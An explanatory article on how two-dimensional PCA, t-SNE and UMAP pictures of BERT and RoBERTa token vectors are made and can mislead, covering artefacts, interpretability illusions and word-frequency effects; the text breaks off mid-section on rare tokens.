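# What low-dimensional pictures of word vectors in masked language models show

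## What are token vectors, and how are they drawn in two dimensions?

A masked language model is a neural network trained to restore missing words in a text. Training hides some of the words in a passage, and the network computes a probability for every word that could fill each gap. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the original word usually gets a high probability. The best-known masked language model is BERT, which Google published in 2018. RoBERTa, a retrained version from Facebook and the University of Washington, followed in 2019.

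A masked language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. No one can tell what a word means by reading 768 numbers, but the numbers also specify a position in space, which can be near to or far from other positions. If the vectors for *cat* and *dog* were close together, and those for *hammer* and *saw* were close together somewhere else, the arrangement would reflect some of what the words have in common. To look for such patterns, researchers reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions and plot them. What the plot can show depends on which vectors they include and which reduction method they use.

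### One sentence through BERT

*A study on the embedding spaces of the BERT language model* (Luisto, 2024) follows one sentence through the model: "Then the bear waited for the door to open with a serendipitous smile." A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed list of about 30,000. Common words are one token each. The rarer word *serendipitous* is split into five (*se*, *ren*, *di*, *pit*, *ous*), and the full stop is also a token, so the sentence has 18 in total. The list is a compromise between using whole words, which would require an enormous list and still fail on typing errors, and using single letters, which would leave the network to work out spelling before anything else. Each token in the list has an index number, so both occurrences of *the* have the same number, 1103.

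The index picks out a row in a large table. This row is the token's vocabulary vector, a list of 768 numbers that is the same in every sentence. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters. The table holds about 22 million numbers, a fifth of the model's parameters. BERT adds two more vectors to the vocabulary vector, one for the token's position in the sequence (there are 512 positions) and one for whether the token belongs to the first or second of two passages. The two occurrences of *the* now have different vectors, but only because their positions differ.

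Then come the layers, 12 of them in the standard model. Each layer begins with a step called attention, which mixes the vectors of the sentence with one another. For token *j*, with vector Eⱼ, one attention unit computes

Eⱼ → Eⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢⱼ Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is a contribution computed from token *i* and αᵢⱼ is a weight that depends on how well tokens *i* and *j* match by a measure that the network has learned. Twelve such units work side by side in every layer. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds the result to what was there before and rescales it. Out come 18 vectors of 768 numbers, the same shape that went in, and the next layer repeats the procedure with different learned numbers.

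From the first layer onward, the vectors are contextual. In Luisto's example, the word *The* enters the model with the same vector in "The cat." and "The hat." but leaves the first layer with a different vector in each. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. It produces 13 sets of vectors for each text, one at the input and one after each layer, so anyone drawing a picture has to choose which set to use. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large both have 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

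### The training objective

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random as targets. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the target is *hairy*. A special mask symbol replaced the target 80% of the time, a random word replaced it 10% of the time, as in "my dog is apple", and the target stayed unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. In every case, the model had to output the original token. A final step uses the last layer's vector at the target's position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so it is 4.6 if *hairy* gets a probability of 0.01 and 0.7 if it gets 0.5. Training slightly adjusts every number in the model, including those in the vocabulary vectors, to lower the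 penalty.

The 80/10/10 rule matters for the pictures because researchers usually draw the vectors of ordinary text, which contains no mask symbols. Under this rule, any visible word may be a target or a wrong word, so the model needs a useful contextual vector at every position, not only at the masked ones, to keep its penalty low. Devlin and colleagues tested the rule by feeding the trained model's vectors, unaltered, into a separate system that finds names in text. As expected, vectors from a model trained with the rule scored slightly higher (94.9) than vectors from a model whose targets were always masked (94.0).

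BERT was also trained to tell whether two passages followed each other in the original document. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) dropped that task and found that results stayed level or improved slightly. It kept the masked-word objective, but chose new masks each time a passage came up, increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes and used a different list of about 50,000 tokens. The two models therefore have different tokens in different spaces, so a BERT picture and a RoBERTa picture do not line up point for point.

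In autoregressive models such as GPT, which are trained to predict the next token, each token's vector depends only on that token and the tokens to its left. The *The* of "The cat." and the *The* of "The hat." would therefore have identical vectors in every layer of GPT, since nothing precedes either of them, whereas in BERT the following word makes them differ from the first layer onward. Findings about GPT-type models can suggest what to look for in a masked model, but they do not establish that it is there.

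Masked training is still in use. ModernBERT, released at the end of 2024, reworks BERT's design for longer texts and faster processing. Masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA (2025) use the same exercise to generate text, starting from a stretch of mask symbols and filling it in over several rounds. But most of the classic pictures show vectors from BERT or RoBERTa.

### The distributional hypothesis

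The training objective makes no reference to meaning. The expectation that meaning will turn up in the vectors anyway rests on the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954: words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, separate two sorts of evidence that a learner could take from context. One is which words occur around a given word, as *honey* occurs around *bear*. The other is which words share the same neighbours, as *bear* and *wolf* do even if they seldom stand in one sentence. Filling gaps calls on both. The surrounding words narrow down the candidates, and two words that fit the same gaps call for much the same predictions. (How this pressure turns into a particular arrangement of vectors is the subject of a later section.)

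The hypothesis is hard to test in people. A child who learns the word *bear* from conversation has probably also seen a picture of one, and the effects of the two can't be separated afterwards. A model trained only on text is a cleaner case because its input contains only sequences of symbols. Any information its vectors hold about bears must come from the patterns in which tokens occur and the design of the network. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude from the fluency of today's models that distributional information is sufficient for "reasonably human-like language performance".

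That conclusion is plausible but narrow. Fluent handling of the word *bear* does not show that the vectors also capture relations among the animals themselves. Zimmerman and colleagues cite the linguist Magnus Sahlgren's remark that it is unclear in what sense distributional patterns convey meaning. A fair test also needs a standard that does not come from the same text, because otherwise it only compares similarity of context with itself. That standard could be people's judgements of similarity, or a map if the words are names of cities.

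### Which vectors go into the picture

Published pictures of token vectors fall into a few types that look alike but show different things. The simplest plots every token in the vocabulary as one dot, using its vector from the embedding table before any layer has changed it. Luisto notes in a later essay, *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, that such a plot can include all of the roughly 30,000 vocabulary vectors, while a plot of contextual vectors can only show a sample, because no one can run a word through all its possible contexts.

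In the essay, PCA flattens BERT's vocabulary into a shape like Pac-Man with a tuft of hair on top, and someone in a seminar audience asked what the tuft was. Luisto then coloured the dots by type and found that it consisted of numbers, written as digits, as words such as *thousand* and *fifth*, or as Roman numerals. None of the flattening methods used information about which tokens were numbers, so the grouping was a property of the vectors. BERT's list includes every one-digit and two-digit number but only 258 numbers with three digits and 304 with four, and most of the four-digit ones are years from about the past five centuries. A number that the tokenizer splits into pieces has no dot of its own, so the picture covers all of BERT's tokens but not all of the language.

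A plot of token vectors also can't separate *bear* the animal from *bear* the verb, because they share one vector and so one dot. Pieces that continue a word, like the *ous* in *serendipitous*, make up 22% of BERT's tokens, and many of them mean little or nothing alone.

To see how a model represents words in context, researchers run passages through it, save the vectors from one or more layers and plot one dot per occurrence. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* is a detailed recent example, though it covers the autoregressive models GPT-2 and LLaMA. It used passages from books published before 1919 and recorded the vectors at six points within every layer. Such plots can show how groups form or dissolve from layer to layer and how a token's position in the sequence affects its vector. They are harder to interpret because the word, its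 neighbours and its position all affect where a dot lands. A tight cluster may be one repeated word, a single topic, or the opening tokens of all the passages. The choice of text also matters, because a sample of old books leaves out everything people have started writing about since. Luisto made interpretation easier for BERT by changing only one word between two texts. He took "The mouse was gone. The cat sat useless.", replaced *cat* with *computer*, and drew each token's path from layer to layer for both versions.

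A picture can also show one word in many contexts, so that every dot is an occurrence of, say, *bear*. All the dots start from the same vocabulary vector, so any difference between them must come from their context and position. This is the natural way to look for word senses, since the animal and the verb can separate into two groups if the layers treat them differently. Zimmerman and colleagues followed a few tokens through RoBERTa-large in this way, and noted that most work instead compares vectors across many different tokens. A picture of *bear* alone cannot show whether its vectors lie nearer to those of *wolf* than to those of *hammer*. Some words have several vectors (*serendipitous* has five), so for either kind of contextual picture the researcher must average them or choose one.

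### PCA

Flattening begins with a decision about what "near" means. One option is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. The other common choice is cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

cos(v, w) = ⟨v, w⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

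Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the oldest of the usual methods and the easiest to check by hand. It drops every point straight onto a flat surface, like a shadow, choosing the surface on which the dropped points spread out most. For *n* vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the steps are as follows.

1. Centre the cloud. Compute the average vector μ and subtract it from every point.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. For BERT-base this is a table of 768 by 768 numbers. Each entry records how far two coordinates rise and fall together across the cloud.
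3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions *v* for which Cv = λv. The number λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the cloud along that direction.
4. Keep the two directions with the largest eigenvalues. The position of a point along each of them gives its horizontal and vertical place in the picture.
5. Report how much has survived. The share of variance along a direction is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

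A toy example with two coordinates instead of 768 shows all of this. The points (7, 7), (3, 3), (6, 4) and (4, 6) have the average (5, 5), and centring turns them into (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their covariance matrix has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 4, along the rising diagonal, and 1, along the falling one. To reduce the points to one dimension, PCA keeps the rising diagonal, which accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance. The points (6, 4) and (4, 6) then land on the same spot, although they are almost three units apart in the original plane. Points that are far apart in a PCA picture are therefore far apart in the original space, but points that coincide in the picture may not be close there.

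The share of variance captured by the two plotted directions is the first number to look for in a picture of BERT vectors. If the vectors varied equally in all 768 directions, any two would capture 2/768 of the variance, or about 0.26%. A much larger share means that the vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and the picture shows the directions in which they vary most. Those directions may not be the interesting ones. According to ICLR Blogposts, PCA assumes that variance indicates meaningful structure, and that assumption can fail.

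Centring the data can change the result considerably. In the toy case, skipping it changes the eigenvalues from 4 and 1 to 54 and 1, so the first direction appears to hold 98% of the variance instead of 80%. Most of that 98% reflects how far the cloud lies from the origin rather than its shape. ICLR Blogposts skipped centring on purpose, to keep the position of the origin in its pictures. Language-model vectors tend to lie to one side of the origin, so it is worth checking whether the data behind a picture were centred.

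### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA is linear, so straight lines in the original space stay straight in the picture. Its only setting is the number of dimensions. The two other standard methods can bend straight lines to keep neighbouring dots together. Both place the dots and then move them step by step to reduce a measure of mismatch between the picture and the original cloud.

In t-SNE that measure compares two sets of probabilities. For every pair of points, the method computes a number pᵢⱼ that is large if the two are close in the original space, and a corresponding number qᵢⱼ from their distance on the page. It then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which Luisto describes as the average surprise of someone who expects one distribution and meets the other. A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart has a large *p* and a tiny *q* and adds a lot to the sum,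 while a distant pair drawn too close adds little. t-SNE therefore keeps neighbourhoods together but does not reliably preserve the distances between them. The user sets the number of steps and the main setting, perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point.

UMAP starts from a network of ties. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, connect each point *i* to its *k* nearest neighbours and give every tie a strength between 0 and 1:

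w(i → j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and the method adjusts σᵢ until the strengths of the *k* ties add up to log₂ k. Distances are therefore scaled separately for each point. The tie to the nearest neighbour always has strength 1, and with 15 neighbours the total is always about 3.9, however close or distant those neighbours are. The tie from *i* to *j* can differ in strength from the tie from *j* to *i*, so UMAP combines the two strengths as a + b − ab, which turns 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.9. It then lays out the network by making tied dots attract each other and randomly chosen pairs repel, with forces that fade until the dots stop moving.

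The user chooses the number of neighbours, the number of dimensions of the picture, the smallest distance allowed between dots, and the number of rounds. McInnes and colleagues regard the smallest distance as mostly a matter of looks. The number of neighbours matters more. A small value shows fine detail and tends to break the cloud into many separate groups, while a large value shows the overall layout and blurs the detail. Because the method relies on random sampling, two runs on the same vectors give different pictures. The axes have no meaning, unlike those in PCA, which are the directions of greatest variance.

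Sources differ on how distinct t-SNE and UMAP are. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) contrasts t-SNE's probabilities with UMAP's network and says UMAP better preserves the large-scale structure. McInnes and colleagues, who invented UMAP, put both in the same family of neighbour-based methods. They say only that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale structure, and they advise readers who care mainly about that structure to consider another method. The clearest advantage they report for UMAP is speed. It took about 200 minutes on three million static word vectors from Google News, while a fast version of t-SNE took several days.

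Luisto compared all the methods on two rings linked like a chain. PCA projects the rings onto a plane, like a shadow. This is true to their geometry, but makes it hard to tell that there are two separate objects. t-SNE and UMAP separate the rings and show clearly that each is a loop, but they don't show that the rings are linked or that no flat sheet could pass between them.

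## How far can a two-dimensional picture be trusted?

A two-dimensional picture cannot preserve all the information in vectors with 768 coordinates. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each preserve different information, so which features of a picture readers can trust depends on the method that produced it.

### What PCA leaves out

The directions that PCA keeps aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Suppose one of a model's 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 20 and the other 767 each have a standard deviation of 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the first coordinate has a variance of 400 and the others have a combined variance of 767. The first coordinate therefore accounts for about 34% of the total variance and becomes the horizontal axis of the picture. The others tie at about 0.09% each, so chance differences in the sample determine the vertical axis.

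Suppose the model's second coordinate separates words by meaning, with animal words around −2, an equal number of tool words around +2, and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Sorting the words by that coordinate alone would misclassify about 2% of them. Its variance is 1 + 2² = 5. If a third coordinate has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and PCA uses it for the vertical axis instead. The animal and tool words then overlap in the plot, and the two groups are not visible. A PCA plot that shows no groups is therefore weak evidence that the vectors have none.

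The large coordinate also accounts for about a third of the average squared distance between points, so it affects t-SNE and UMAP too. Real models contain such outlier dimensions, which the next section discusses. A few unusually long vectors can also distort a picture. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the vector at the first position of a passage is far longer than the others. They warned that a few such vectors can hide the structure among the rest in both PCA and UMAP.

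PCA can also bend a plain ordering into a curve. Imagine tokens for 100 consecutive years, where each year differs from the one before it by one unit in a fresh coordinate: the first year is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (1, 1, 0, …), and so on. These vectors contain an order and nothing else. Their principal components turn out to be cosine waves. If *t* runs from 0 at the first year to 1 at the last, a year's position is proportional to cos(πt) on the first axis and to cos(2πt) on the second. Since

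cos(2πt) = 2 cos²(πt) − 1,

the years lie on a parabola. The first and last years sit at one height and the middle years at the other, as if the ends of the century had something in common that the middle lacked. They don't. The second axis only repeats information from the first in a different form, yet the two axes hold 61% and 15% of the variance, so the arch looks well supported. Plotting the first axis against the third, cos(3πt), gives an S-shaped wave.

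Similar arches and waves appear in many datasets where neighbours resemble each other and the resemblance fades smoothly with distance. Statisticians call the arch the horseshoe effect. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a critical review by De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), cites a 2008 analysis by Diaconis and colleagues among several studies of artefacts that arise when people draw data in few dimensions. BERT's real year tokens form a thin curve in Luisto's t-SNE and UMAP pictures and a more scattered line under PCA. Their ordering appears with all three methods, so it is probably in the vectors, but any bend in the line may be an artefact of the method.

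### How t-SNE and UMAP change clusters

t-SNE can make faint groups look distinct. To see how, start with the neighbour probabilities. For a point *i*, the probability of picking *j* as its neighbour is

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is a distance in the original space and σᵢ is a scale that the method fits to each point so as to match the chosen perplexity. Add a constant *C* to every squared distance. The numerator and every term in the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the picture.

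Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 2 units apart. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 100 and 103, which gives a second dataset with distances of 10 and 10.15. Points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group in the first dataset, but only 1.5% farther apart in the second. t-SNE draws the same two clusters for both.

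Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved a general theorem about this cancellation. They measured separation with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is a point's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is 0.5 in the first example above and about 0.015 in the second. They proved that any dataset with groups has an "impostor", another dataset whose silhouette score is as close to zero as one likes but whose possible t-SNE pictures are exactly the same at every perplexity. They built an impostor for a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE picture was almost impossible to tell apart from the original's.

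In the impostor, though, each point still has the same neighbours in the same order, and only the differences between near and far have shrunk. Random noise has much the same effect on real data. If each of 768 coordinates contains independent noise, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that ignores this constant can reveal real groups. Bergam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increases, all the distances become nearly equal, but t-SNE still shows two groups. A separate cluster in a t-SNE plot can therefore reflect a real difference, but the empty space around it doesn't measure how large that difference is.

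Cluster sizes are equally unreliable. If the points in one group are ten times as far apart as those in another, t-SNE fits a scale about ten times as large to each point in the sparser group, so the probabilities within the two groups are the same. If the groups are well separated, the picture shows them at about the same size despite their different densities. UMAP also scales distances point by point and loses differences in density in a similar way.

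Small changes in the data can change the picture as much as large ones. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, so that there were no groups, and altered the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures depending on the alteration, and UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data. The researchers chose the alterations to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs. But distances between points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, and this instability arises when they are.

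Adding a single point can make t-SNE hide real groups. In another of their tests, t-SNE correctly separated 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. They then added one point at the average of all the others. Because of the high dimension, this point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE pulled them together around it until the two groups disappeared from the picture. The PCA picture hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several such points could change its clusters too.

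They repeated the attack on vectors from RoBERTa, one for each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 central points halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE picture. Adding 1,100 points far from the articles left the topics intact, but t-SNE absorbed the added points into the existing clusters. This happens because t-SNE tends to give every point close neighbours on the page, even if it has none in the original space. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier at its true distance, and found that PCA does much better at this. t-SNE is therefore a poor tool for finding tokens that lie apart from all the others.

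The starting arrangement of the dots also affects the result, because t-SNE and UMAP stop moving them when no small step improves the picture, even if a different start would have led to a better one. According to UMAP's documentation, the method can split one cluster into several, showing finer clusters than the data contain. The choice of settings can also make a picture misleading. Luisto noticed a large loop in many UMAP pictures of BERT's vocabulary and asked whether it might be an artefact, but had not yet tried other settings.

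*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that t-SNE recovers groups that are well separated in the original space. This doesn't justify inferring groups in the data from islands in the picture, which is what a reader needs to do, and the impostors show that the picture is not a reliable guide to how strong a grouping is. The proof also may not apply to a given dataset. According to Bergam and colleagues, Yang and others (2021) found real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show after reasonable tuning, and these datasets did not meet the separation conditions of a later version of the proof.

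Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP distort gene data so badly that they are unreliable even for exploration, and compared the pictures to art. De Bodt and 20 colleagues, including UMAP's inventor Leland McInnes, defend the pictures as a source of hypotheses that other methods should then test. They compare the pictures to a microscope and report that, in their own work, a picture of research abstracts revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. They also point out that automatic clustering draws less criticism although it forces every point into a cluster. Their defence is convincing for pictures used to suggest hypotheses, but it doesn't support articles that draw a conclusion from a picture alone.

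### Is the cloud a low-dimensional surface?

A two-dimensional picture would lose little if the vectors lay on a smooth two-dimensional sheet folded up inside the larger space. UMAP's design assumes that the data lie on a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions around every point. The surface of a sphere, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. UMAP does not test this assumption, and will fit a manifold even to data that do not lie on one.

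*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) tests that hypothesis by counting neighbours. When points are evenly spread, doubling the radius multiplies the number of points inside a circle on a flat sheet by four, and inside a ball in a solid block by eight. The count grows as the radius to the power of the dimension, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius has a slope equal to the dimension. For the token # in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

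On a manifold with gentle curvature, the slope around a token should stay constant as the radius grows. A statistically significant change in slope counts as a rejection. The paper also tested a looser structure, the fibre bundle, which one can picture as a sheet with some thickness. Up close such a sheet looks three-dimensional, and from farther off it looks two-dimensional, so the slope may fall as the radius grows but may never rise. A significant rise rejects the fibre bundle as well. Robinson and colleagues applied both tests around every vocabulary vector of four autoregressive models, with these results:

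| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle (small radius / larger radius) | Median dimension (small radius / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. But a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so even a few well-established exceptions count against it, and a failure to reject is not evidence that the space is regular around the other tokens. The estimated dimension also varies widely within each model. In GPT-2 at small radii, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Llemma and Mistral use the same list of tokens but have irregularities in different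 places, so the token list alone cannot explain them.

A very sharply curved manifold could also produce these changes of slope. The researchers also set the range of radii partly by inspecting the curves for a sample of tokens. The safest reading is that these four vocabularies do not lie on a smooth, gently curved surface. The researchers did not test BERT or RoBERTa.

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, set aside 994 of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-base as invalid. These are numbered "unused" vocabulary entries that correspond to no piece of language, and their vectors are very similar to one another. After subtracting the average vector of each set, Hadfield found an average remaining length of 0.125 for the unused tokens and 1.176 for the 29,528 valid ones. Two unused tokens are therefore typically about 0.18 apart,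 and two valid tokens about 1.7. A plot of the whole vocabulary that includes the unused tokens will probably show a dense clump of almost a thousand dots that has nothing to do with language.

Hadfield's measure of dimension uses the singular values s₁, s₂, …, which are proportional to the spread of the centred cloud along its principal directions:

dimension = (Σ sₖ)² / Σ sₖ²

The result ranges from 1, when all the spread lies in one direction, to 768, when the spread is equal in all 768 directions. For the invented model with one coordinate of standard deviation 20, it is (20 + 767)² / 1,167, or about 531. So a cloud can have a third of its variance on one axis and still spread through hundreds of dimensions.

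For random samples of BERT's valid tokens, the average result rose from 11% of the 768 dimensions with 100 tokens to 85%, or about 650 dimensions, with 10,000. Part of this rise is inevitable, because 100 points can span at most 99 dimensions. Hadfield did not compute a figure for the full vocabulary, but 650 dimensions is already far more than a picture can show. For samples of 512 tokens, the result fell steadily through the layers, from about 380 dimensions at the start to about 120 after the last layer. Those samples were random tokens rather than sentences, so ordinary text may behave differently.

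Points on a curved surface can still score high on this measure. The 100 invented years from earlier lie along a single curve, but they score about 18 because the curve keeps turning into new directions. Hadfield's numbers and the slopes for GPT-2 measure different things and should not be compared directly. Hadfield's numbers are more useful for judging a flat picture of BERT's vocabulary, because they suggest that any two straight axes will miss most of the variation.

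### The risk in naming clusters

Even a picture without distortion needs interpretation. Someone has to read the sentences behind a cluster of contextual vectors and decide what they share, and that decision depends on which sentences were in the sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this dependence can badly mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT-base and took one vector per sentence, from the special marker that opens each input. They then chose individual coordinates, which they call neurons, and read the ten sentences with the highest values on each.

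Each of three text collections, on its own, would have supported a confident but different label for coordinate 221 of the same model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that scored highest on this coordinate asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

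Coordinate 221 was typical. Across the four collections, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single coordinates, 82% of the sets from random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real features of the sentences, but random directions produced them about as often as coordinates did.

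Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same neighbourhood and share something. Second, each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. A UMAP picture shows the four collections as separate clusters, and a simple classifier using the full vectors can also tell them apart. A reader who didn't know where the sentences came from might mistake those clusters for kinds of meaning. Third, the people looking for patterns varied greatly in how readily they saw them. One person found about one pattern for every two sets, while another found more than one and a half per set.

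The paper still found that some directions in BERT have a stable association with particular words, though reading the top ten sentences from one collection is a poor way to find them. For 915 common tokens, the researchers ordered sentences along each coordinate, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one end to the other. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of token-coordinate pairs, a share that chance alone would almost never produce.

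The obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of units that help predict a particular next token, drew its examples from a large mix of text collections and found that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a unit responded most strongly to only one kind of text. Mixing collections also brings back the problem of clusters that reflect the source, so each dot needs a record of its sentence's source.

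### Checks

The following checks need little beyond the vectors and the model. They are most useful when the researcher decides on the categories before drawing the picture.

1. Repeat the picture. Run t-SNE or UMAP several times from different random starts, with small and large values for the number of neighbours, and leave out a random tenth of the points in some runs. Be suspicious of any group that comes and goes. A group that stays may still be faint, since the impostor dataset would pass this check at every perplexity.

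2. Measure the groups in the full space. Compute the silhouette score from the original vectors, and count how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own category. The two can disagree. If noise fills hundreds of coordinates, the silhouette score will be close to zero even for groups that one coordinate separates perfectly, so a low score calls for a further test, such as a simple classifier tried on words that played no part in fitting it. For PCA, look at the next few components as well as the two in the picture.

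3. Draw the same picture from an untrained model, with BERT's design but random numbers in place of the learned ones. Occurrences of one word may cluster there too, because they all start from the same vocabulary vector. Learning can explain only the structure that the untrained model lacks.

4. Shuffle the labels. Compute a score for how well the animals and tools separate, then hand out the labels "animal" and "tool" at random 999 times and compute it again each time. If the labels had no connection with the vectors, the true ones would beat all 999 random versions only once in a thousand tries. The categories may also differ in word frequency or in the number of tokens per word, in which case the labels should change places only between words that match in those respects.

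5. Label the clusters blind. Mix sentences from each cluster with random sets of the same size, and give them to at least two people who don't know which are which. The random sets show how often people find a pattern in nothing, as in the 14% that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured. Then repeat the exercise with text from a different source and see whether the names still fit.

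## Why does word frequency shape the picture?

Common words and rare words tend to occupy different regions of a language model's vector space, whatever they mean. *Begin* and *commence* are near-synonyms, but *begin* appears far more often in English text, and that difference alone can separate their dots in a picture. A cluster of common words and a cluster of rare words may therefore look like two kinds of meaning.

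### Regions of rare and common words

Researchers first noticed the effect in static word vectors, which older methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute from which words occur near each other. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) describes a 2018 finding by Gong and colleagues that rare words lie in a different region of the space from common ones. In such a space, a rare word's nearest neighbours are likely to be other rare words, even if a common word is closer to it in meaning.

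According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), Mu and Viswanath described a related pattern in the same year. All the vectors in a set had a large part in common, and the few directions in which they varied most reflected word frequency rather than meaning. A PCA picture of static vectors can therefore mostly show word frequency, even though PCA does not take word counts as input.

Li found the same separation in a masked model. He ran random sentences from the British National Corpus through RoBERTa-base, used PCA to plot the contextual vectors from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and coloured the 20% least frequent tokens differently from the rest. The rare tokens occupied their own region in all four plots.

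He also measured the effect without flattening the vectors. For each layer, he took the token vectors from 1,000 sentences and computed their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance *d* of any new vector *y* from the centre is then

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

This formula measures distance in standard deviations. A step of 2 in a direction where the cloud has a standard deviation of 2 counts as 1, and so does a step of 0.1 where the standard deviation is 0.1. Li computed a score based on this distance for every token in 5,000 other sentences and correlated it with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Frequent tokens lay near the centre and rare ones towards the edge, partly because frequent tokens supply most of the vectors in running text, so the centre falls among them.

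The relation was strong in the lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa and weakened towards the top, though a little remained in the last layer. In XLNet, a model that learns to predict tokens in shuffled orders, it eventually disappeared. Li says it is unclear why the relation weakens. One possibility is that vectors in the upper layers contain more information from the surrounding text, so the identity of the token matters less, but he did not test this. Frequency is a bigger concern in a picture of layer 1 than of layer 10.

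Frequent tokens also have shorter vectors than rare ones, according to two studies cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). Cosine similarity ignores these differences in length, so it can give a word different neighbours than straight-line distance does.

### Why rare tokens move together

A model's output step can push rare tokens together during training. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, worked out how. The step takes the final vector *h* at some position and computes the probability of each token *k* with a formula called the softmax:

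P(k | h) = exp⟨h, wₖ⟩ / Σₗ exp⟨h, wₗ⟩

Here wₖ is the output vector of token *k*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Many models, including BERT, save parameters by using one table for both input and output, so wₖ is also the vocabulary vector of token *k*. Any effect the output step has on these vectors will therefore appear in a picture of the vocabulary.

Suppose the right answer at some position is *hairy*. A simple training step of size η adds η(1 − P)*h* to the vector of *hairy*, where P is the probability the model gave it. This moves the vector towards *h*. The step also subtracts η times each other token's probability times *h* from that token's vector, which moves it away from *h*. A common token is often the right answer, so training pulls it towards many different values of *h*. A very rare token is almost never the right answer, so nearly every step pushes it away.

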